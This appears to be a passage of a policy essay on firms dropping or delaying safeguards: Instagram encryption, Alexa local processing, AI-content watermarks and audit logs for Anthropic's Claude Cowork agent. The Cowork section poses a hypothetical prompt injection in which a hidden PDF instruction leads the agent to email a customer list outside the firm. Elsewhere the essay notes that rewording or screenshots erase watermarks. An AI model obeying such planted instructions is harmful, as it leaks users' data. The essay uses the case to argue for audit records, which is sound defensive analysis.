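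The year after Messenger's encryption became the default offers a rough test. Fallon McNulty of the national clearing house testified that its tip line suffered a "severe decline" in the quality and quantity of reports in 2024, according to the legal news service MLex. Encryption probably explains part of the fall in quantity, since Meta's own staff had predicted one. The lack of human review is a more likely cause of the poor quality, which led about two-thirds of the country's specialist police units to temporarily stop accepting Meta's tips. McNulty also said the situation had since improved. *Meta's Exploitation Reporting Needs Work, NM Judge Told* (Salvatore, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an executive of a child-protection organisation blamed both encryption and "ongoing quality issues" for making useful reports harder to deliver.

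The judge reached a mixed conclusion in August. He found that the most significant harm came from algorithms that recommended adults and teenagers to each other. He ordered Meta to stop recommending the accounts of under-18s to adults they weren't connected to, and to block messages from those adults. Both measures can work whether or not the messages are encrypted.

He refused to ban encryption on Facebook, which has few teenage users in New Mexico, and found that WhatsApp's encryption did more good than harm. Meta had already removed encrypted chats from Instagram, and he barred it from restoring them for New Mexico users for five years without the state's agreement or the court's permission, even if many users ask for them.

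Child safety is a much better reason than low use for removing encrypted chats from Instagram, at least for teenagers' accounts. It is a weaker reason for adults' accounts, and Meta could have limited the feature to adults, as it did in its first Instagram test. An adults-only version would still have hidden abuse images that adults send each other, and it would have depended on Meta knowing users' ages, which the court found was difficult. But it would have kept encryption for many of the people who most needed it.

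Meta publicly gave the weaker reason, low use. That may have been the deciding factor, but the company may also have been reluctant to argue that encrypted chats endanger children while it was defending its encryption of Messenger in court.

### Alexa's "Do Not Send Voice Recordings"

An Echo speaker listens for a word such as "Alexa", records the request that follows and normally sends the recording to Amazon's servers, which interpret it. With a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" turned on, the speaker processed the audio itself and did not send the recording to Amazon's cloud.

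Only three Alexa models offered local processing: the Echo Show 15, the Echo Show 10 and the fourth version of the smaller Echo Dot. Their owners also had to be in the United States and have the device set to English. Amazon told reporters that less than 0.03% of customers used it, according to Newsday.

Amazon emailed those customers that the option would end on 28 March 2025. It was adding generative AI features to Alexa that relied on cloud processing, and it wanted to focus on the privacy tools that customers used most and that worked well with those features.

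The technical part of this explanation is sound. Umar Iqbal, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, said in the university's *How Alexa is listening* that the speakers don't have the processing power to run large AI models. An Echo Dot could not have run the new assistant by itself, so anyone who wanted the new features had to send some data to a server.

That doesn't explain why people who were happy with the old features had to give up the setting. Amazon could have left it on the three older models and warned their owners that the new assistant wouldn't work with it. But the company would then have had to maintain two ways of handling speech, one of them for a very small group, and it's reasonable to want to avoid that. Iqbal thought there were more private ways to build such an assistant, and cited Apple, which he said was more selective about the data its products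 send to the cloud.

Amazon moved everyone who was still using the old setting to "Don't save recordings", which offers weaker protection. Recordings now leave the house, and Amazon processes them but doesn't keep them. That limits what a later data leak could expose, but users have to trust Amazon with the audio. Moving people automatically was still the right choice, because those who missed the email might otherwise have had their recordings saved as well.

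The Conversation (2025) reported that from the same day, customers who chose not to save recordings would lose Alexa's personalisation features, including Voice ID, which lets the speaker recognise who is talking. This change made Amazon's remaining privacy option less attractive, which may lower its usage rate too.

Iqbal said that Amazon wanted to use voice commands to train Alexa+, its new assistant, and that technology companies had typically used such data to personalise advertising. As with Instagram, so few people were affected that this is unlikely to be why Amazon removed local processing. Recordings from fewer than 0.03% of customers would add almost nothing to Amazon's supply, particularly after it had switched those customers to a setting that doesn't save recordings. Amazon more likely wanted to simplify its engineering.

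### What 0.03% of customers means

Most Alexa customers may not have been able to use the setting, so Amazon's figure of 0.03% may understate how popular it was among those who could. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alexa has 100 million customers and that 1% of them, or one million people, have one of the three speakers, live in the United States and use it in English. If 0.03% of all customers use the setting, that is 30,000 people, or 3% of those eligible, which is 100 times Amazon's figure.

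The result depends heavily on the share who were eligible, which Amazon's figure leaves out.

| Share of customers who could use the setting (invented) | Share of those people who used it |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 30% |

The rate of use also depends on how many eligible customers knew about the setting. If 1% of customers were eligible and only one in five of them had heard of it, 15% of those who knew about it turned it on. Because Amazon said "less than 0.03%", all these results are upper limits. Amazon may also have used "customers" to mean only eligible customers, in which case the figure needs no correction and use really was tiny.

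Counting only eligible people doesn't necessarily justify keeping the feature, since even 3% is a small group for which to maintain a separate speech system. But the loss of a feature that 3% of eligible people had made the effort to find would be harder for Amazon to dismiss than if the figure were 0.03%.

Meta's phrase "very few people" is too vague for a similar calculation. It can be consistent with the Global Encryption Coalition's warning that the removal would expose "millions of users" to harm. For example, if a service had two billion users (another invented number), 0.1% of them would be two million people.

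Instagram's regional limits probably reduced use by more than the share of people they excluded, because both people in an encrypted chat need the feature. If 10% of users had it and people chatted at random, only 1% of pairs could use it. People mostly talk to others in their own country, so the effect would be smaller, but it would be greatest for those with friends or family abroad.

### How the two removals compare

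| | Instagram's encrypted chats | Alexa's local processing |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Off, and users had to start a new chat each time | Off |
| Availability | Some regions | Three Echo models, in the United States, in English |
| Company's evidence of low use | "Very few people" | Less than 0.03% of customers |
| Substitute | WhatsApp, with equally strong protection if both people use it | "Don't save recordings", which is weaker and disables Voice ID |
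| Likely gain for the company | Less upkeep, easier scanning for abuse and possibly less legal pressure | One way of processing speech, which suits the new AI features |

Amazon had a better technical reason for removing local processing than Meta had for removing encrypted chats, but Instagram users had a better substitute. They could get the same protection from another free app, though they had to persuade each friend to use it too. Alexa customers who wanted recordings to stay at home had no equivalent setting and would have had to stop using the speaker or buy a different product.

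Meta removed encrypted chats from Instagram despite public criticism, whereas in 2016 a day of criticism led Amazon to promise to restore encryption on its Fire tablets. Meta gave almost two months' notice, and privacy groups used the time to object. But restoring encrypted chats would have angered the children's charities that welcomed the removal, and Meta would have had to defend the decision before a judge who was about to rule on child safety.

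## Visible and invisible marks on AI-made content

A mark showing that AI made a picture mostly protects people who see the picture later and might take it for a photograph, whereas encrypted chats and local voice processing protected the people who turned them on. The person who made the picture gains little from the mark and may find it a nuisance. Google and OpenAI now rely mainly on marks that people can't see. These annoy hardly anyone, but they help viewers only if software reads them and displays the result.

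### How the marks work

A visible mark is one that people can notice without help, such as the small sparkle that Gemini, Google's AI assistant, puts on its pictures. Viewers can see it even if they had no reason to suspect that AI made the content.

C2PA metadata is signed information about a file's origin, stored with the file. The name comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group behind the format, and companies also call the information Content Credentials. When ChatGPT makes an image, the process is roughly this:

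1. OpenAI's software writes a record of which company and tool made the image, and when.
2. It calculates a fingerprint of the image, then signs the record and the fingerprint with a secret key that only OpenAI holds.
3. A checking program later uses a matching public key to confirm that OpenAI signed the record. It also recalculates the fingerprint to see whether the image has changed.

If a user edits the image in ChatGPT, the software adds the edit to the record. OpenAI demonstrated this in 2024 by adding a Santa hat to a picture of a caterpillar. The signature makes the record hard to forge, but the picture looks the same with or without the record.

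An invisible watermark is part of the content itself. Google's SynthID makes small changes to an image or a sound that people don't notice but a detector can find. The watermark can survive a screenshot, which loses the metadata, but it holds less information than metadata does. According to OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a check may detect the watermark without showing which model made the content or when.

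A text watermark has to be in the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. In *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand*, Hamamoto (2026) explains a method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. Before the model picks each word, the method uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary into a green half and a red half. The model is then slightly more likely to pick a green word. A reader can't tell, but a detector with the key can count the green words.

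If a 200-word passage contains 130 green words, the excess is unlikely to be chance. Ordinary passages of that length would contain about 100, and fewer than one in 50,000 would contain at least 130. A 20-word message with the same share would contain 13, but about one in eight ordinary messages of that length would contain at least that many. The detector therefore needs a fairly long passage to provide strong evidence.

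When several words would do equally well, such as "overcast" or "grey" in Anthropic's example of a cold day, a language model normally uses a random number to choose between them. SynthID's method for text, a version of which Anthropic uses for its model Claude, bases the choice on a key and the preceding words instead, without favouring any group of words. Anyone with the key can then check whether the choices match. Sums and computer code carry little of the watermark because they offer few such choices. For example, there is only one correct way to complete "2 + 2 =".

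Some of these marks are much easier to lose than others.

| Mark | Who can read it | What ordinary handling can do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible logo | Anyone who notices and recognises it | Cropping a picture to fit a page can cut it off |
| C2PA metadata | Anyone with software that reads the format | Uploading, converting or taking a screenshot can lose it |
| SynthID in images and audio | Anyone with access to a suitable detector | Compression, cropping and other edits can weaken it |
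| Text watermark | The company with the key, and people it allows to check | Rewriting or translation can erase it |

Metadata is the most fragile of these marks. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that saving an AI-made video to a laptop before posting it on another platform was enough to strip the metadata, so someone could remove it without knowing it existed.

### Google's visible mark

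On 30 May 2025 Google began putting a visible mark on videos from Veo, its video model. Google's *We're bringing Veo 3 to more countries* (2025) described the mark as an additional step, because SynthID was already in everything the company's generative models made. From the first day, Google exempted videos that subscribers to Ultra, the plan with the most access to Veo, made in Flow, its filmmaking tool.

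In November 2025 Google launched an image model called Nano Banana Pro and removed the sparkle, a visible warning that a picture is AI-made, from Ultra subscribers' pictures. It also let people upload an image to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI had made it, according to PhoneArena's *Google upgrades their image creation with Nano Banana Pro*. The app checks the image for an invisible mark.

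Ultra subscribers were paying for a plan that explicitly advertised videos without the visible mark (PiunikaWeb, 2026), and they complained when it started appearing on their videos in March 2026. In *Regression*, a post on Google's developer forum, Lashari objected that a visible star was disrupting projects that use one generated picture as the starting point for the next step. Someone replied that developers with a paid key didn't get the star.

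Unlike Microsoft, which had charged extra for a safeguard, Google charged extra to remove one. The logo made the cheaper plans less useful to professionals, just as the chips IBM added to its cheaper printer slowed it down. Google therefore had a commercial reason to keep the logo on those plans, which incidentally benefited viewers. But viewers got no visible warning about videos from the subscribers with the most access to the model.

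This arrangement lasted until the summer of 2026. In July, Josh Woodward, the Google executive in charge of Gemini, asked users what they wanted fixed and received more than 1,400 replies in 12 hours. Removing the watermarks from Nano Banana came sixth in the ranking in 9to5Google's *Google asks for Gemini app feedback & details top 10 requests*. Woodward promised to see what Google could change, given that AI rules differ between countries.

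On 14 August Google made the visible mark optional for everyone on images, videos and songs, except in countries where the law requires it. TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* (2026) reports that Woodward announced the change with the words "Papercut fixed", and lists China among the exceptions. The option started in Gemini and Flow, with Google Search to follow. Android Authority's *Google now lets you remove the watermark from Gemini's creations* (2026) quotes Google as saying that SynthID and C2PA metadata will always stay in the files.

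A user of Omni, Google's newer video model, complained in *Omni cannot be used as a tool for production of any kind* that the logo ruined videos for any purpose, from an Instagram post to a feature film. The same user had no objection to the invisible watermark. This matches the economic model, which would predict that when two marks have a similar purpose, customers ask a company to remove the one they notice.

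The 1,400 replies are weak evidence about the logo's value, though, because they came from people who make things with Gemini and had seen an executive's request for feedback. People who see Gemini's pictures elsewhere had no particular reason to reply, and a viewer who had avoided a mistake because of the logo wouldn't think of it as an app feature to defend.

Google did not grant every request on the list. The tenth was to loosen the limits on making pictures of celebrities, which Google decided to keep for the time being. Celebrities have lawyers and publicists, so a fake picture of one could be expensive for Google. Someone fooled by an unmarked picture is much less likely to cost the company money. That may not be why Google treated the two requests differently, but it fits the pattern.

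Competition probably mattered too. TechRadar pointed out that the change made Gemini match ChatGPT, which doesn't put a visible mark on its images unless the user asks for one. Google had been charging for unmarked images, which would have been hard to keep doing when a rival offered them for free.

The best evidence that the law protected the logo is that it stayed compulsory only in countries with marking laws. Gemini's users there presumably dislike it as much as users elsewhere, and the engineering is the same. The law doesn't explain everything, though. A mark that customers don't notice needs less legal support, and Google had SynthID in all its AI output more than a year before the EU's rule on machine-readable marks took effect in August 2026.

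Google can argue that the logo did little good for the trouble it caused, because someone determined to deceive people would have removed it. But some misleading pictures start as jokes or illustrations and spread when other people share them without the explanation. The logo would often have stayed on those pictures. Whether the invisible marks can replace it depends mostly on social media companies.

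### OpenAI's unreleased text watermark

OpenAI had a text watermark long before it released one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson began work on it during a two-year safety project at the company. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the tool had been ready for about a year and could be released at the press of a button. The Decoder (2024), summarising that report, described the tool as 99.9% effective given enough text.

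The 99.9% figure is ambiguous. "Effective" could mean that the tool found 99.9% of watermarked passages or that 99.9% of its verdicts were right, and these can be very different. The length condition also excludes many of the emails and short answers that people might want to check.

*There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024) also quotes the Journal's report on OpenAI's two surveys from April 2023. Worldwide, supporters of a detection tool outnumbered opponents four to one. Among ChatGPT users, 69% expected cheating detection to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if OpenAI added watermarks and a competitor didn't.

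The survey asked users what they would do if OpenAI marked its text and a rival did not. The Decoder's summary leaves out the rival and says that nearly a third of users would be put off by a text detector, which makes it sound as though they objected to detection itself. If every large company marked its text, users would have less to gain by switching, and the survey doesn't show how many would still use ChatGPT less.

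The two results are compatible. A teacher might want to detect students' use of ChatGPT but not want anyone to detect it in the teacher's own reports. A text watermark mostly benefits readers, while the customer who wrote the prompt risks exposure.

Quality tests can miss some reasons users object to watermarks. Google tried its text watermark on about 20 million live Gemini responses, and the rate of thumbs-up ratings changed by only 0.01%, according to Hamamoto. Users evidently didn't find the text any worse. But a student who is afraid of being caught using AI has no complaint about the essay's quality, so the test wouldn't have detected that objection.

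Besides the ease of evasion and the possible stigma for non-native English speakers, OpenAI warned in 2024 that even if a detector wrongly flagged only a small share of human text, it would make many errors across a large volume of text.

The worries about evasion and stigma reinforce each other. If experienced cheats know how to avoid detection, more of the people the tool identifies, as a share of the total, will have nothing to hide, such as someone who asked ChatGPT to tidy up a job application. That is a good reason to be careful about who gets the detector and how they use the results. It is a weaker reason to have no watermark, since OpenAI could have marked the text and kept the detector private, as it later did.

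OpenAI also had commercial concerns. According to The Decoder, its staff discussed the watermark again in June 2024 and decided to evaluate less controversial alternatives. They also wanted a plan by the autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation, without which the company would "risk credibility as responsible actors". Outsiders can't tell how much weight each concern had, because all of them were reasons to wait.

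### Is ChatGPT's text watermarked now?

OpenAI's text watermark is not available to most users. OpenAI announced it on 5 October 2026, and it was due to reach eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, on all plans, over the following weeks. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that outside the EU only developers can get it, by turning it on for some models.

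The mark has probably reached individual users in the EU by now. Hamamoto could not confirm on 6 November that it had. Providers had until 2 December to bring their older models into line with the EU's rules, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), so OpenAI had a strong reason to finish the rollout by then.

OpenAI calls the new method textGrain and set its detector to mistakenly flag about 1% of unmarked text. At that setting, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and in about 95% of passages twice as long. It did substantially worse on mathematics, which allows less choice of words.

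Editing quickly weakened the watermark. Hamamoto cites press reports that detection fell from about 92% to 66% when the company's testers replaced a tenth of the words with synonyms. Rijo reports that detection fell to 17% with a quarter of the words changed. Someone who drafts with ChatGPT and then revises thoroughly may erase most of the watermark without meaning to.

The false-positive rate matters most when few of the texts come from AI. Suppose an organisation checks a million 150-word passages, and ChatGPT wrote a tenth of them with the watermark on. At the published rates, the detector would flag 80,000 of the 100,000 ChatGPT passages. It would also flag 9,000 of the 900,000 human ones, so about one flagged passage in ten would have been written by a human. Punishing everyone whose passage was flagged would harm many people who hadn't used ChatGPT.

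OpenAI cites the risk of such errors as a reason for keeping the detector off the public web. Approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use it, but an ordinary teacher or reader can't check a text. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

These limitations closely resemble the ones OpenAI described in 2024. The new method may well be better, but translation and rewording still defeat it, so a technical breakthrough probably doesn't explain the release. OpenAI attributes the EU rollout to the law. A safeguard that the company reportedly had ready in 2023 reached ChatGPT about three years later, and only in the region that required one.

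Rival companies interpreted the same law differently. Anthropic began marking text from new Claude models worldwide in August 2026 because it had no durable way to limit the watermark by region. Google had added its watermark to Gemini's text in 2024, when no such legal deadline applied. This suggests that companies sometimes mark text without legal pressure, although Google's users may not have known about the watermark.

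Even people answering customers' questions could be wrong about whether text was watermarked. In a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, someone who had checked with the team corrected an earlier reply and confirmed that the text does carry the watermark. An invisible mark avoids complaints from users, but customers without a detector couldn't tell if a company quietly stopped applying it to text.

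### Checking an image

OpenAI has done more to mark images and video than text. It began adding C2PA metadata to DALL·E 3 images in early 2024, and later put visible watermarks on Sora videos. In the same period it tested a classifier that guesses from an image's appearance whether AI made it. The classifier recognised about 98% of DALL·E 3 images but flagged only 5–10% of images from other companies' models. This kind of classifier has to be updated as new models appear. Watermarking avoids that problem but requires each model's developer to add the mark.

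On 19 May 2026, OpenAI adopted the SynthID watermark for images through a partnership with Google and previewed a public tool that checks uploaded images for the watermark and OpenAI's metadata. The watermark may remain even if the metadata has been lost. In July, OpenAI extended the checker to audio and offered developers a way to build the checks into their own software, so a social media company could also use them.

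The checker can support the conclusion that OpenAI's tools produced an image, but it can't show that an image is genuine. OpenAI's images from before it adopted these marks may have none, and the tool doesn't cover other companies' images. A user might easily read a negative result as "this is real", and OpenAI warns against that in its documentation.

Gemini and Google Search also let people ask whether a picture is AI-made (Thurrott, 2026). But someone with a suspicious picture doesn't usually know which company's model made it. OpenAI shares Google's watermarking technology but built its checker for its own output, so a thorough person may have to try several tools. In August 2026, Indicator found detectors for only six of thirteen companies, and its testers fooled all but one of the detectors.

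Few people will go to this trouble, so the checker's usage rate will look tiny next to the image generator's, but the checker can still be useful. If a fake photograph of a flood reaches a million people and a single journalist checks it, the resulting article or platform label can inform many of the others. The State Department's email log helped 21 other organisations in a similar way. However, the correction arrives after people have seen the picture, whereas a logo would have been there from the start.

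### What social platforms show

A social media company can read the invisible marks automatically and label the post, which would spare viewers from checking it themselves. In May 2024, TikTok became the first such company to promise automatic labels based on Content Credentials, Fortune (2024) reported. Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube have also promised to label AI-made content.

In March 2026 Indicator published a test of those promises. A journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, then posted them on the five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 14% (15 of 105 images).

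One journalist's uploads over a few weeks can't give precise rates, and the results depended on the device as well as the tool and the platform. But the test was fairly easy, because the files came from three large companies that have promised to mark their output. Material from tools that add no marks would presumably do worse. All the platforms except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit, in October 2025.

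Some of the failures came from incompatible formats. Meta's image generator didn't seem to add C2PA metadata to its images, although Meta sits on the coalition's steering committee. Instead, it labelled them as AI-made in a metadata field maintained by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. Instagram recognised some of those images as AI-made, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, according to IPTC.

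Brendan Quinn, the IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that the companies could implement C2PA "tomorrow" if they made it a priority. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, concluded that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". That is a reasonable description of Instagram but a little harsh on LinkedIn and Pinterest, which labelled two-thirds of the files.

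These results weaken the case for Google's August decision. A logo would add little if platforms labelled nearly every AI-made picture, but on Instagram it would have been the only visible warning on 90 of the 105 test images. Google controls the invisible marks in its files but not what Instagram does with them, and YouTube, which Google owns, had failed to label about half. Google gave users the switch before anyone had shown that the labels could replace the logo.

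Some companies are also trying methods that don't depend on marks. Axios reported in August that LinkedIn was testing a button for posts that seem like "AI slop", and that Substack had built in detection software from Pangram. Such software can detect text from a model that adds no watermark, but it relies on the style of the writing, which makes it harder to be sure about any particular author.

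### Meta's label for edited images

Visible labels can also cause friction. In May 2024 Meta began labelling posts on its platforms "Made with AI". It soon found that the label also appeared on content with only minor AI edits, as it explains in Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. This understandably surprised many creators, since a photographer who uses an AI tool to remove a speck of dust hasn't made the photograph with AI.

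Meta first changed the label's wording to "AI info", which covers both AI-generated and AI-edited content. Later in 2024, it moved the label for AI-edited content off the post and into a menu. According to Meta's help page, users still have to open the post's options to find this information for AI-edited content. Content that AI generated from scratch can carry the label on the post itself.

The first change corrected a misleading label, but the second went further than the complaint required. It put the label for every edit behind the same menu, even though "edited" can describe a removed speck of dust or a person added to a crime scene. C2PA metadata can record which edits someone made, so Meta could in principle keep a prominent label for the changes most likely to mislead. That would serve viewers better, though it would take more work and the company would have to decide which edits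 count as harmless.

Moving the label into a menu also affects how much use it appears to get. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* counts a view whenever the "AI info" label appears on a user's screen, and an action when someone clicks on it to learn more. Everyone who scrolls past a post can see a label on it, but once the label is in a menu, presumably only people who open the menu see it, so its numbers will fall even if viewers care about it as much as before. The lower count is therefore not good evidence of lost interest, just as the number of people who found Instagram's encryption setting was hard to interpret.

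Instagram has recently given the people who post more responsibility for labeling AI-made content. Hutchinson (2026) reported on 2 December 2026, in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, that it was expanding enforcement and expected creators to label their own AI-made images and videos. This could help where the marks have been lost, because the creator knows how the content was made, but it works less well when the creator doesn't want the audience to know.

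Advertisers seem to be in that position. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, reports that Resemble AI, a company that sells detection software, examined Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands. Its software flagged about one file in 11 as containing AI-made media, and only two of those 3,379 files disclosed it. Resemble has an interest in finding a problem, and some of the flags may be wrong. But the sample must have contained about 37,000 files, so even if the software wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine ones, only about 340 flags would be false. That would leave some 3,000 AI-made files, of which at most two disclosed AI use.

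## Activity records for Claude Cowork

When an AI agent works on an employee's computer, the employer may need to find out what it did there. Anthropic released such an agent, Claude Cowork, in January 2026. For roughly the first 200 days that businesses could use it, the records Anthropic offers for audits left out the work Cowork did on their computers. Anthropic had built the records for its chat product and launched Cowork without them, so it hadn't removed an existing safeguard.

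### What an investigator needs

*Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (Nolan, 2026) describes software that can read, analyse, change and create files on a user's computer. The software can also use tools, such as a web browser or a connection to the company's email.

Suppose an accountant asks Cowork to summarise a folder of supplier invoices. One invoice is a PDF with a hidden instruction to email the firm's customer list to an outside address, and Cowork follows it. This kind of attack is called prompt injection, and Anthropic warns customers that its risk in Cowork is "non-zero".

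Two weeks later, a customer complains. The firm's investigator needs to know what the accountant asked for, which files the agent opened, which tools it called, whether a person approved the email, and whose account it was. If the prompt wasn't recorded, the investigator can't tell an attack from an employee stealing data. Without a record of approvals, the firm may blame the accountant for an action the software approved automatically.

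### The first 200 days

Anthropic already offered large customers three kinds of record for ordinary chats. Audit logs list events such as sign-ins and new conversations, but not the text of the conversations. Data exports are bulk copies of conversations. The Compliance API lets a customer's own security software fetch activity events, chats and files.

The late March 2026 version of Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* said that Cowork appeared in none of the three, and advised organisations that needed audit trails for compliance not to enable it "for regulated workloads". An unofficial guide, Claude for Operators' *Audit & Compliance*, had described the gap in February. Each session's history stayed on the user's computer and administrators couldn't export it centrally, so the investigator in the example would have had to ask for the accountant's laptop.

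The warning was clear, but Cowork was on by default. Only an owner of the organisation's account could turn it off, and the switch applied to everyone. A firm with 500 employees, 20 of whom handled regulated data, had to turn Cowork off for all 500, ask Anthropic for an exception, or trust the 20 not to use it. In April, Anthropic gave Enterprise customers control over which teams could use Cowork.

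| Date in 2026 | Change | Days since business customers got Cowork |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Preview for individuals on the Max plan | |
| 23 January | Preview for Team and Enterprise plans | 0 |
| 24 February | Optional event stream | 32 |
| 9 April | End of the preview on Mac and Windows | 76 |
| 3 August | Compliance API covers sessions in the cloud (beta) | 192 |
| 11 August | Compliance API covers sessions on users' computers (beta) | 200 |
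| 26 August | Both leave beta | 215 |

Most of these dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes* for its apps and its *Claude Platform release notes*. The 23 January date comes from *Claude Cowork Is a Productivity Test Enterprises May Fail* (Barry, 2026). Anthropic's notes confirm only that Enterprise plans included Cowork by 12 February. Counting from that date, the gap for sessions on users' computers would be at least 180 days.

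Cowork on the web and mobile, which runs on Anthropic's servers, had a much shorter gap. Anthropic began releasing it on 7 July and added its sessions to the Compliance API 27 days later.

Missing records are fairly easy to defend in a preview, when customers expect an unfinished product, but harder to defend after 9 April, because Anthropic was by then promoting Cowork for use across whole companies. Sessions on users' computers stayed out of the Compliance API for another 124 days.

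### The optional event stream

The first partial remedy was OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending live records of software activity to monitoring tools. CMOtech Asia reported that the February update added it to Cowork.

Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes an event stream that can include prompts, tool calls, file access, errors and the user's email address. For each action, the stream also records whether the user approved it, the user rejected it, or the software went ahead under existing permissions. All events that follow from one prompt share an identifier, so an investigator can reconstruct the steps.

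Cowork sends no activity records until an administrator enters the address of a collector, the program that receives them. Even then, current versions leave out the text of prompts, Claude's replies and the details of tool calls unless the company also changes a setting on each employee's device. No setting adds this content for sessions that start on the web or a phone. Some older versions sent it unless the company turned it off.

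Leaving the text out makes sense because a log of every prompt would collect a company's secrets in one place. But a firm that set up the collector and missed the second setting would see only that a tool ran and whether the accountant approved it, not the accountant's request or the email.

Anthropic still warned on its help page in October that the stream "doesn't replace audit logging for compliance purposes." According to Anthropic's technical guide, the software that sends the events runs by default on the employee's device and uses its network connection. This is one likely weakness, since the record may have gaps if a laptop can't reach the collector.

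### What the Compliance API added

The August extension gave companies a transcript of each session. Anthropic records a conversation on its own servers as each request reaches the Claude model, according to its *Retrieve session transcripts*. The recording requires no extra software on the user's computer and collects only data that Cowork was already sending.

Cowork's requests were already reaching Anthropic's servers, so the company didn't need a new way to get the data off people's laptops. That weakens the claim by MintMCP, which sells a product to fill the gap, that it was "an architectural limitation". Anthropic still had to build storage, access controls and a way to retrieve transcripts, which is real work, particularly for such sensitive records.

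By November 2026, the two kinds of record covered different parts of the investigator's list.

| Question | Event stream | Compliance API transcript |
|---|---|---|
| What did the user ask? | Only if the company turns on text capture | Yes |
| Which files did Claude open? | Connected folders, and single files if text capture is on | File names and text, without images or PDFs |
| Which tools did it call? | Yes, with details if text capture is on | Yes, with inputs and text results |
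| Did a person approve each action? | Yes | Not among the contents Anthropic lists |
| Whose account was it? | Yes | Yes |

A company that wants to answer all five questions therefore needs both. Even then, the investigator might not find the cause of the leak. If Cowork sent the invoice to the model as a PDF, the transcript has only a placeholder where the hidden instruction was, and someone has to find the original file. Transcripts also omit the model's written reasoning, which might have shown why it sent the email.

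By default, the Compliance API cuts off each tool input at 10,000 bytes. If each customer in the stolen list takes up 50 bytes, the transcript would show only about the first 200, though the investigator can request up to about a megabyte.

Anything that happens on the computer without reaching Anthropic's servers is missing too. Anthropic says the transcripts show what someone asked Claude to do and what it returned, "not what occurred on the device". Sessions that ended before recording began for an organisation don't appear either, so a company that discovers an earlier leak has to rely on the event stream, if it had set one up, or on data from the laptop.

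On 24 September, Anthropic also removed file names and document titles from the Compliance API's activity feed, including from entries already recorded, according to its release notes. Enterprise customers can look the names up with a more powerful access key, but companies that have only a developer account can't create that key, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*. A file name can be confidential (such as "redundancies-march.xlsx"), so there is a case for limiting who sees it, but the change made the feed less useful in an investigation for developer accounts.

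### Who gets the records

Only Enterprise customers can get Cowork transcripts, and only after the organisation's Primary Owner, who has the highest level of control over its account, turns on the Compliance API (Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*). Audit logs are also limited to Enterprise plans. They go back 180 days, and Anthropic lists no Cowork-specific events for them. Team customers can use the event stream. Individuals on the Pro and Max plans get none of these records.

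Team plans are the most exposed of the business plans because of their other defaults. According to Anthropic, as of October new Cowork tasks on Team plans started in a mode called "Automatically approve", which was off by default on Enterprise plans. A small company that never opens its settings could have an agent that approves many of its own actions, with no central record of what it does on employees' computers. Smaller companies may have less to lose, but they are less likely to employ someone who would notice this.

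Anthropic keeps transcripts of sessions on users' computers for six years by default. For organisations that have turned on its settings for HIPAA, the American law on health privacy, the limit is 30 days. A short limit leaves less patient data for a thief to steal. But a hospital that learns of a problem after six weeks will have no transcript unless it saved its own copy.

An Anthropic training page suggests that a company with no process for reviewing the records could leave the Compliance API off for now and write down what would make the company turn it on, because a record nobody reviews "isn't actually a control". Unreviewed records don't help detect an incident, but they can help answer questions later. A company can answer those questions only from records it was already keeping, as the same page acknowledges and the 2023 attack on Microsoft's email service showed. Concern about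 storing sensitive text is a better reason to leave the recording off than having nobody to read the records.

### How Microsoft handles Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and other Microsoft office programs, has a better default. If a customer has auditing turned on, Microsoft automatically logs Copilot interactions in the standard version of its audit service. Each entry lists the user, the time, the program, and the files or emails that Copilot accessed. It can also flag a suspected prompt injection and the file it came from. Entries refer to messages by number and omit their text, which customers can retrieve from other records.

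Microsoft charges separately for logging other companies' AI apps. A customer has to turn on usage-based billing and pays by the number of entries, which Microsoft keeps for 180 days. Some charge is reasonable, because logging costs money and Microsoft earns no subscription fee from a rival's assistant. But the charge gives a company that uses several assistants a reason to log only Microsoft's. A Claude Enterprise customer can avoid it by using Anthropic's own records.

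Automatic logs can be incomplete. Some Copilot file accesses were missing from audit records until Microsoft fixed the problem in 2025. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, from Office 365 for IT Pros, describes a test after the fix in which the files appeared in the log. It also says that Zack Korman, who had reported the fault, found dealing with Microsoft's security team frustrating. Korman publicly objected that Microsoft wasn't telling customers. Customers had no update to install, because the fault was in Microsoft's own service, but a company that had relied on an older log to rule out a leak had good reason to want to know.

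### Did regulated buyers bring the records?

One explanation for Cowork's history is that banks, hospitals and law firms won't buy a product without activity records, so the developer adds them once it wants those customers. In the economic model, these buyers raise R, the profit that depends on having the safeguard.

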